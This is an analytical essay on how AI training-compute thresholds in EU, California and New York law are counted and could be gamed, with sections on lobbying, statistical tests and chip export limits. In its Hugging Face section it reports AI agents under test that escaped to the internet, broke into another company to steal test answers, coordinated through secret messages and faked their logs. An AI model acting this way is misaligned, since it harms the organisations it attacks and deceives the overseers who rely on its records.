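Later training stages used to add very little compute. Erben and colleagues put the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B at roughly 1% of its pretraining compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, they cite an estimate that later stages took about 20% of total training compute. With that same share, a developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining would finish at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, over the EU threshold.

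The compute used for reinforcement learning is also easy to undercount. The model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, and making the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games but only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. A developer that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would include the practice games, and the Commission's general rule appears to include them too.

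The Commission is stricter than its advisers about merged models. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would count 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues preferred to count only the largest of the ten, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They conceded that a developer could exploit this method by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

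The exclusion for exploratory research is the one most relevant to Goodhart's law. The Commission gives the example of research that leads to more efficient training techniques. In the toy model's terms, a developer never has to include in C the compute it spends on raising A. It can run large experiments to find a method that needs less compute, then count only the smaller run that follows. Counting the research would be awkward, since it may benefit dozens of later models, including competitors'. But excluding it means that the rules don't limit the response that the theory predicts.

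### A model near the EU threshold

Synthetic data can decide which side of the threshold a model falls on. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 10% below the EU threshold. But suppose 2 trillion of those tokens are synthetic, and the developer generated them privately with a model of 500 billion active parameters. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, because the generator makes predictions without learning from them:

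2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model is over the threshold. If the developer had generated 4 trillion tokens and kept the best half, the total would be 1.3 × 10^25.

The developer has several legal ways to bring the total back under the threshold. It could use a smaller generator with 200 billion active parameters, which would add only 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 9.8 × 10^24. The data might be slightly worse, but if it is good enough, the developer also saves money. Alternatively, it could publish the synthetic data. The exemption for publicly accessible data doesn't exclude data that the developer published itself, so the total would apparently fall back to 9 × 10^24. But the developer would be giving competitors a dataset that was expensive to make.

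Some developers will not be able to calculate this properly. A company that buys synthetic data, or generates it with a competitor's model, may not know how large the generator was or how many samples the seller threw away. In the April draft, the AI Office allowed "reasonable estimates" in such cases. The final text has only the general 30% margin, which is hard to meet when the generator's size is a trade secret.

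### Models that another company modifies

Companies often take a finished model and train it further. The Commission generally treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed figure would be stricter for companies that modify large models.

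A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk category, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission usually considers a model general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP.

This leaves a gap just above the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so the second company does not become a provider. The first company never crossed the threshold, though it would have had to notify the Commission if it had done the extra training itself or paid someone to do it.

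The AI Office's April draft would have avoided this gap by adding the two amounts together and giving the second company the full systemic-risk duties if the sum passed 10^25. Without that rule, a model's total compute can reach about 1.33 × 10^25 before anyone takes on those duties, unless the Commission designates the model on other grounds. Few companies are likely in this position yet, since most modifications use far less than a third of the original compute.

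### California and New York

California's definition is much shorter. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers must count the compute used for the first training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes they make to the model.

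California's threshold counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which closes a possible loophole. Researchers have built models that replace most floating-point multiplications with simpler operations on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that for one such design the 6 in 6ND could fall to about 0.16, although they base that figure on energy use rather than a count of operations. Europe's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer using such a design could at least argue for a much lower total there.

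California leaves more room than Europe on synthetic data. Its definition, as Orrick reports it, does not mention data generation. If the developer in the worked example operated at ten times the scale, it would use 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^25 for generating data. It could argue that generating data is neither a training run nor a modification, so the model is below 10^26. Europe's guidelines settle the equivalent question. In California, a court or a new law would probably have to settle it, because legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope by regulation, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted.

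New York's original RAISE Act had a more elaborate definition. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, as well as models distilled from them, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final version covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

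Dropping the cost condition removed one way the law's coverage could drift. At the toy model's invented price of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million. If the price halved, developers could have used nearly twice as much compute without meeting the condition, even if nobody had changed the law or tried to avoid it.

### Lobbying over the count

A company can also try to change the definition. According to the German parliament's lobbying register (*EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025), Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the German economy ministry a three-page paper on 23 June 2025. The paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked for several changes to the Commission's draft. A week later the Commission presented a version of the guidelines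 to the member states.

Microsoft wanted developers to be able to leave out the compute they use to generate synthetic data. It argued that developers are unlikely to include a whole synthetic dataset in the final training data, so the compute has no direct connection to what the model learns from. It also argued that isolating the compute used to generate the included portion is technically infeasible.

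The Commission counts the compute used to generate discarded samples, which answers much of Microsoft's objection. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten needed all 100 to find those ten, and counting them all means nobody has to isolate the portion used. The objection is stronger when a developer uses one dataset for several models, because the guidelines do not explain how to divide the compute among them.

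The company also asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, preferably before the duties began to apply in August 2025. It said the existing threshold was too blunt and likely to cover less capable models than legislators had intended. It would have preferred to let developers use capability tests as an alternative.

Microsoft also objected to adding an original model's compute to that of later modifications. It argued that the company modifying a model might not know the original figure, and that a small firm could take on heavy duties after a trivial change. Microsoft, which trains models itself, also warned of an effect in the spirit of Goodhart's law, in which developers just below the threshold might skip minor safety modifications to avoid crossing it.

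These requests would have reduced the industry's obligations, but independent experts supported two of them. Erben and colleagues also recommended a threshold of 10^26, because 10^25 would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would not have counted the compute used to generate synthetic data that developers can reuse for other models, partly because an auditor can rarely tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic or which model generated them. They acknowledged that the Act's recital supports counting it.

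The Commission kept the 10^25 threshold and the duty to count private synthetic data. It dropped the rule that added compute from later modifications to the original total, as Microsoft had asked, and it exempted public synthetic data. It had also held a public consultation, so Microsoft's paper may have had little influence on either change.

### Choosing a method and misreporting

The evidence for lobbying is direct, since the paper and its sender are on a public register. But lobbying changes the rule without changing developers' methods. If Microsoft's lobbying on synthetic data had succeeded, the developer in the worked example would have reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^25 for an identical model. Anyone comparing compute reported before and after the rule change would have had to correct for it.

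There is only indirect evidence that developers pick whichever lawful method gives the lower figure. The guidelines allow it, and the average gap of 1.4 between estimates shows that developers have room to do it, but not that any of them has chosen a method to get a lower figure. Erben and colleagues warn that every legal definition of compute creates incentives for designs that comply technically while defeating its purpose. This is a forecast based on little data, because most leading developers do not disclose how they divide their compute.

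A European developer can also notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold and argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk category. The Act reserves that category for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises every year. The developer of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 might have a good case. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument, but the option still gives developers of mediocre models less reason to push their compute estimates below the threshold.

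Misreporting means giving the regulator a figure the developer knows is wrong. Erben and colleagues discuss it as a theoretical problem, and no case is publicly known. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that developers report honestly. Developers could also hide a training run altogether, and regulators would then have to rely on cloud companies, monitoring of large computing clusters and whistleblowers to find it.

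Erben and colleagues suggest catching false figures by comparing hardware and structural estimates, checking them against cloud companies' records, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The performance check depends on the relation between compute and performance, which Goodhart's law puts in doubt. A developer that has found a method twice as efficient will look like one that has reported half its compute. As more developers find such methods, the check will produce more false alarms.

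## Are developers sizing training runs to stay under the legal lines?

If developers are avoiding a compute threshold, training runs should bunch just below it. Economists look for the same pattern in tax records. When a tax bill jumps at a certain income, some people earn or report slightly less to stay under the cut-off. In a 2013 study of Pakistan, Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem found many taxpayers just below such cut-offs and few just above them.

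To run the test on AI models, an economist would sort them into narrow bins by the logarithm of their training compute. She would set aside the bins near the threshold, where avoidance could have changed the counts, and fit a smooth curve to the rest:

n̂(x) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x² + …

Here x is the logarithm of compute, n̂(x) is the number of models expected in the bin at x, and the βs are fitted constants. She would then take the actual counts, n(x), in the bins just below the threshold and add up how far they exceed the curve:

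B = Σ [n(x) − n̂(x)]

If developers have shrunk their runs to get under the threshold, B will be positive, and the same sum for the bins just above the threshold will be negative. The width of the gap above the threshold indicates how much compute developers will give up to avoid the duties. If runs are scarce between 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but normal beyond that, a developer that had planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP was roughly indifferent between complying and cutting the run by a sixth.

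The test assumes that the distribution would be smooth without the law. But 10^25 and 10^26 are round numbers, and a manager might choose one as a compute budget simply because it is round. Researchers could check for this by also looking for bunching at 10^24, where the duties don't change, and at the legal lines before legislators adopted them.

### How many models the test needs

Tax studies use many thousands of returns, but only a few dozen models have come near either threshold. Suppose the curve predicts four models in a narrow window below the line. If developers choose independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and chance alone produces eight or more models 5.1% of the time and nine or more 2.1% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the economist could reject chance only if she found at least nine models, more than twice the number expected. If avoidance had doubled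 the expected count to eight, she would still miss it about 59% of the time because she would find fewer than nine. If the curve predicted 40 models, an excess of about 30% would be enough to reject chance.

Even four models are a lot to expect in a narrow window. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) studied how developers had divided compute among models of different sizes. They found that models ten times larger, measured by training compute, had received about 8 to 13 times as much compute in total. That implies roughly equal numbers of models in each tenfold band. The window from 0.8 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP covers about a tenth of a band, so the band from 10^25 to 10^26 would have to contain about 40 models for the window to be expected to contain four.

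The choice of curve is also partly a matter of judgement. Kumar and Manning decided against fitting a standard distribution to past models, partly because it was unclear whether any standard distribution fitted well.

### The models near each threshold

Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list ends in mid-2025.

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models on Epoch AI's list |
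|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 1.5 to 3 × 10^25 | 7 |
| 3 to 5 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 5 to 7 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 7 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 0 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 |
| At least 10^25, with no exact estimate | 8 |

The six models in the top row all used between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. If developers were sizing training runs to stay under the threshold, there should be a gap in this range. But these models are weaker evidence against avoidance than they seem, because all six came out before the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025. Three also came from Chinese and Saudi developers, who may have had no plans to offer them in Europe.

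Models below the EU line are harder to count. Epoch AI's researchers searched for models that might exceed 10^25 FLOP, so their coverage becomes patchy below that level, where a bunching test needs it to be even. They also identified 22 models that they believe are below the line, but they aren't certain.

Some models were trained with a little less than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24 and Llama 3 70B at 6.3 × 10^24, and Meta reported a figure slightly under 10^25 for its video generator, Movie Gen. Meta probably didn't size Llama 3 70B to stay under the threshold, because it used about as much text to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released a few months later with almost four times the threshold compute.

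Even fewer models are near the American threshold. The two above 10^26 are xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26. Below the line, 23 models have estimates between 10^25 and 10^26. If they were spread evenly, about 2.3 would fall between 0.8 × 10^26 and 10^26, and chance would leave that window empty one time in ten. The expected number was probably lower, because few developers had yet attempted runs of that size. An empty window is therefore almost no evidence that developers are avoiding the threshold.

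### Errors in the estimates

Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 compute estimates as highly precise. It inferred many of the others from the models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating compute to scores, using models whose compute it knew, and then used the curve to estimate the compute of other models. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

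Errors this large can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Estimates based only on scores would have put Qwen2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and Llama 3 70B at 2.0 × 10^25, wrongly placing both over the EU threshold. If several developers had stopped at 0.95 × 10^26 to stay under the US threshold, such errors would scatter the estimates for their models between about 0.4 and 2.1 × 10^26, hiding the bunching.

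Estimating compute from performance also hides the behaviour the test is meant to detect. The middle developer in the toy model cut its compute from 2 × 10^26 FLOP to 0.95 × 10^26 and kept its capability by doubling its efficiency. An analyst who inferred its compute from its benchmark scores would still get about 2 × 10^26, well above the line.

Inflection AI said its 2024 model Inflection-2.5 took 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI nevertheless listed the model at 10^25 FLOP, because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used that much. The higher figure may be right, but Inflection could also have made a better model with less compute by training more efficiently.

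The list also ends before California passed SB 53, so it could show only a response to President Biden's order or early preparation for the EU's rules. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. A test would have more statistical power by then, but a narrow window would probably still contain only a few models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

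A developer knows its own compute much better than outsiders do. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute used to train Anthropic's models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used much less. The Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心) covered the post in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

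This was a surprise because, in October 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) had reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI. It expected the other leading developers to cross the threshold soon.

Jared Kaplan, another co-founder of Anthropic, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, gave the explanation in an essay published the same day. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) mainly discusses whether AI companies could use pretraining loss to set shared limits on development. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, so a model's total training compute is now a much weaker indicator of its capability than its loss is. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single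 run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research.

Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. Much of that compute, such as what goes into the experiments that the EU leaves out, need not be counted in any model's legal total.

McCandlish did not give totals for individual models or say which ones were below the line. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted McCandlish's later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which California also counts. Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates the size of AI models, replied that "most" allows for exceptions. He thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and perhaps Opus 5.5, had probably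 used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that several earlier Opus models were more likely to be below that level.

Nesov also lowered his own estimates. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and that Anthropic had trained them on 120 tokens per parameter, or 7.8 × 10^13 tokens. The formula 6ND then gives:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After the disclosure he thought 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter more likely:

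6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

If the new guess is right, a well-informed outsider's earlier estimate was four times the true figure and wrongly put the models above the threshold.

The legal total for some Claude models could still be higher than McCandlish's figure. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI build some new models by further training older ones. California counts the first training run together with later changes, so the total for such a model would presumably include the earlier training. According to 机器之心, McCandlish was writing about single training runs, and it is unclear whether he counted earlier ones.

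The LessWrong discussion focused more on international agreements to slow AI development than on California. Many of these agreements would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and backslashN worried that clusters too small to monitor might soon be able to produce dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

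### Efficiency or avoidance?

The disclosure fits Kaplan's explanation better than it fits avoidance. A developer trying to escape SB 53 would use as much compute as it could without crossing the line, so its runs should end just below 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish said that many runs had used far less. Several of Anthropic's models were also well below the line before California had a law. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released between March 2024 and February 2025, used between 1.6 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Claude Opus 4 may have been an exception, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

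Ordinary algorithmic progress is also fast enough to explain the result. The compute needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen by a factor of about three each year, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the recent factor is between 16 and 60.

Anthropic's lobbying also suggests that it did not size its training runs to stay under the legal threshold. Since June 2026 it has asked for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which would probably cover many of the models that are now exempt. If Anthropic had spent money to stay below 10^26, the change it is requesting would make that spending pointless. One could object that the request carries little risk if legislators are unlikely to grant it, and that a lower threshold would burden Anthropic's competitors too. But Anthropic also chose to reveal that its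 models were below the current threshold, which would be odd if it were trying to avoid attention.

A lack of money does not explain why the runs were so small. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the toy model's invented price of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, that quarter's spending would pay for about 100 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Better methods make large runs more productive as well as small ones, so Anthropic could have used its efficiency gains to train even more capable models with more compute.

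Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP to train, fifteen times the SB 53 threshold. Developers have a commercial reason to keep training runs small for models that many customers use every day. A model with more active parameters costs more to run each time someone uses it, so a developer may prefer a smaller model even when it can easily afford to train a larger one. Anthropic would have this reason with or without SB 53.

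Anthropic could still have adjusted a particular run with the law in mind. But it already publishes safety reports on its models, so it would gain little by staying below the legal threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident

How much a developer gains by staying below a threshold depends on what the law requires above it. In July 2026, California's law turned out to require less than many people had assumed.

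OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, on cybersecurity problems. The agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

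SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But on 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He seems to have meant a severity threshold. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law was not intended to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

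California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophe counts, but the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

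The faked logs come closest to meeting the clause on deception. A lawyer might argue that the exception for evaluations should not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not deception. State officials evidently did not think the incident qualified.

The compute line might have excluded the incident as well. Every kind of incident on the list must involve a "frontier model", and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the bill's supporters had narrowed it during the legislative process to exclude models below the compute threshold. Andrš (2026) recounts in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. News coverage of the attack does not give that model's training compute, so it is unclear whether that figure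 exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

The law's definition of an incident was enough to exclude the hack, however much compute the models had used. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls". These changes fit this reading because they concern the kind of incident and when it happens, and would leave the compute threshold where it is.

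Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "no secret" that none of the leading companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If she meant the compute threshold, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 contradicts her, but Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

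If California widens the definition of an incident, the compute line will matter more. For example, a Claude model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP might break into another company's systems after such a change. If the law still covered only frontier models, Anthropic would not have to report the break-in, because the model would be below the line.

California officials have begun to consider wider coverage. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include broader incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. If "all" includes companies that train their models with less than 10^26 FLOP, those companies would gain less from staying below that threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, also calls for California to make sure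 the government is told enough about serious incidents.

The episode weakens the case that developers are sizing training runs to avoid SB 53. A developer above the compute threshold would not have had to report even an attack by hundreds of its own agents on another company, so developers had little to gain from avoiding the reporting duty in the law's first year.

### What developers have said and done

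Direct evidence of intent would be more persuasive than any histogram. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions a concern that companies will keep their models just below 10^26 FLOP, but this is a prediction by observers. Microsoft's 2025 warning about skipped safety modifications is closer to direct evidence, because Microsoft trains models. But Microsoft was describing what others might do while arguing for a looser rule, and it did not say that it had sized any of its own models to stay under a threshold.

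A developer could also train a model of any size and then keep it out of a market. Kumar and Manning warn that compute rules may make companies less willing to release covered models, so forecasts based on past releases would be too high. This kind of avoidance would not cause bunching in training compute, but some models would be missing from a list of public releases.

The best-known case in Europe seems to have been driven by data-protection law rather than the compute threshold. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, but its main complaint was about data-protection law and the use of Europeans' data for training. The larger withheld model was built on a text model trained with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. In the same month Meta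 released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, although it was well over the threshold. If the threshold had been the reason, Meta would more likely have withheld that model.

A developer could also try to stay outside the law by using a model only inside the company. The research model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, but OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for that, since companies routinely develop models they never sell. Andrš argues that the EU AI Act may still apply to models used only in-house.

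### What would reveal deliberate sizing

The most convincing evidence would be a cluster of training runs just below a legal threshold that shifted when the threshold changed. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, and runs that had clustered just below 10^26 began to cluster just below 10^25, better methods or a preference for round numbers would not easily explain the change.

SB 53 also allows a comparison by revenue, because its heavier duties apply only to companies with enough of it. If the duties cause bunching, those companies' training runs should bunch just under the threshold more than smaller companies' runs do. This is hard to test because few smaller companies can afford a run near 10^26 FLOP.

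An individual model could also suggest that its developer sized the training run to stay under a legal threshold. Suppose a company normally trains its models on 60 tokens per parameter and builds one with 550 billion active parameters. At that ratio, it would need 3.3 × 10^13 tokens and about 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP. If it stops at 3.0 × 10^13 tokens instead, the total is 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP, just under the 10^26 threshold. One such case might have an unrelated cause, such as a shortage of good data or a deadline. If several companies cut training short in the same way and always landed just below the threshold, the pattern would be hard to explain without the law.

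Internal records could show whether a developer sized a particular model's training run to stay under a legal threshold. A planning document that compared a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP with one of 0.95 × 10^26 and listed legal duties among the drawbacks of the larger run would be strong evidence. Such a document would most likely become public through a whistleblower, a lawsuit or a regulator's request for information.

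Regulators would also need figures for models on both sides of the line. Tax authorities have returns from people just below a cut-off as well as above it, but California's SB 53 requires no reports on models under 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission is better placed because the AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models, including models below 10^25 FLOP, to record the compute they used and give the AI Office the documentation on request.

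## What happened when other technical thresholds became targets?

Too few developers have trained models near the legal compute thresholds to show how developers respond to them. Regulators in other fields have used technical thresholds for longer, and some of the responses are well documented. The closest case involves the chips that developers use to train models.

### Chips designed around the 2022 limits

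In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, required a licence for any chip that reached two limits at once, and said it would refuse most applications. One limit concerned the speed of the chip's arithmetic:

performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation ≥ 4,800

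The other limit was an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Large training runs need fast connections because thousands of chips work on the same model. Both limits apply to speeds, whereas compute thresholds apply to a total amount of arithmetic.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a performance score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its interconnect runs at exactly 600 GB/s. In November 2022 Nvidia began selling a version for China, the A800, with the interconnect cut to 400 GB/s, according to CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800*. An Nvidia spokesperson said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export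 Ban*.

Nvidia then did the same with its next chip, the H100. Data Center Dynamics reported that the Chinese version, the H800, had about half the interconnect speed and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it. The rule applied only to chips that reached both the interconnect and performance limits, so Nvidia could sell the H800 without a licence and without reducing its computing performance, which was about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

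The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The model has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives a training compute of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's engineers had to write software to make up for the slower connections between chips, but V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time.

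### The 2023 limits and the H20

American officials concluded that some chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily quotes them. In October 2023 they removed the interconnect limit, according to the National Law Review, and added one on performance density, which is performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density limit was meant to stop companies from combining many small chips to match a large one. A data-centre chip could now avoid the controls in three ways:

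- performance below 1,600, at any density
- performance below 2,400 and density below 3.2
- performance below 4,800 and density below 1.6

Within weeks Nvidia had samples of three new chips for China. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". The H20's performance was 2,368, 1.3% below 2,400, and its density was 2.9. The L20's performance was 1,912 and its density was 3.1, just under 3.2. The L2's density of 5.2 was too high for the second route, but its performance was 1,544, just under 1,600.

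| Chip | Performance | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Position when Nvidia introduced it or the rule began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Reached both 2022 limits |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Below the 2022 interconnect limit |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Reached both 2022 limits |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Below the 2022 interconnect limit |
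| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Below the 2023 limits |

Nvidia designed the H20 with only a fraction of the H100's arithmetic speed. Tom's Hardware put it at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower in AI workloads. But Nvidia restored the full interconnect speed, which no longer counted toward the threshold, and gave the chip more and faster memory than the H100. As a result, the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, according to SemiAnalysis.

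Memory speed accounts for most of that advantage. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, and when it serves few users at a time, its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the H100 can read them about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times. The H20 was therefore the better chip for this work, even though it had 15% of the H100's performance by the legal measure.

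The 2023 limits still made training harder, since a buyer needed almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100. Chinese companies could try to make up the difference by buying more chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, counted more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, awaiting export to companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Together, those chips would have matched the peak arithmetic of about 195,000 H100s. IFP also reported that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, probably in breach of separate rules on supercomputers.

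In April 2025 the government halted H20 exports. Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, so officials were now restricting the features Nvidia had preserved. Officials reversed course three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

### The position in 2026

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and better memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then allowed case-by-case approval of chips with performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

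The MI325X's performance, about 20,900, is as close to its limit as the H20's was. But AMD launched it more than a year before the rule, and officials evidently chose a limit that would include it. A product just below a threshold is therefore weak evidence of a response to it unless the threshold came first.

The 2026 rule also makes it harder to design a chip to fit its limits. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Exporters must explain any changes to its specifications since launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

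In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. China was also restricting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first limited deliveries in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper series, which includes the H200, to China in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Because both governments intervened, these sales are weak evidence of the effect of the American limits alone.

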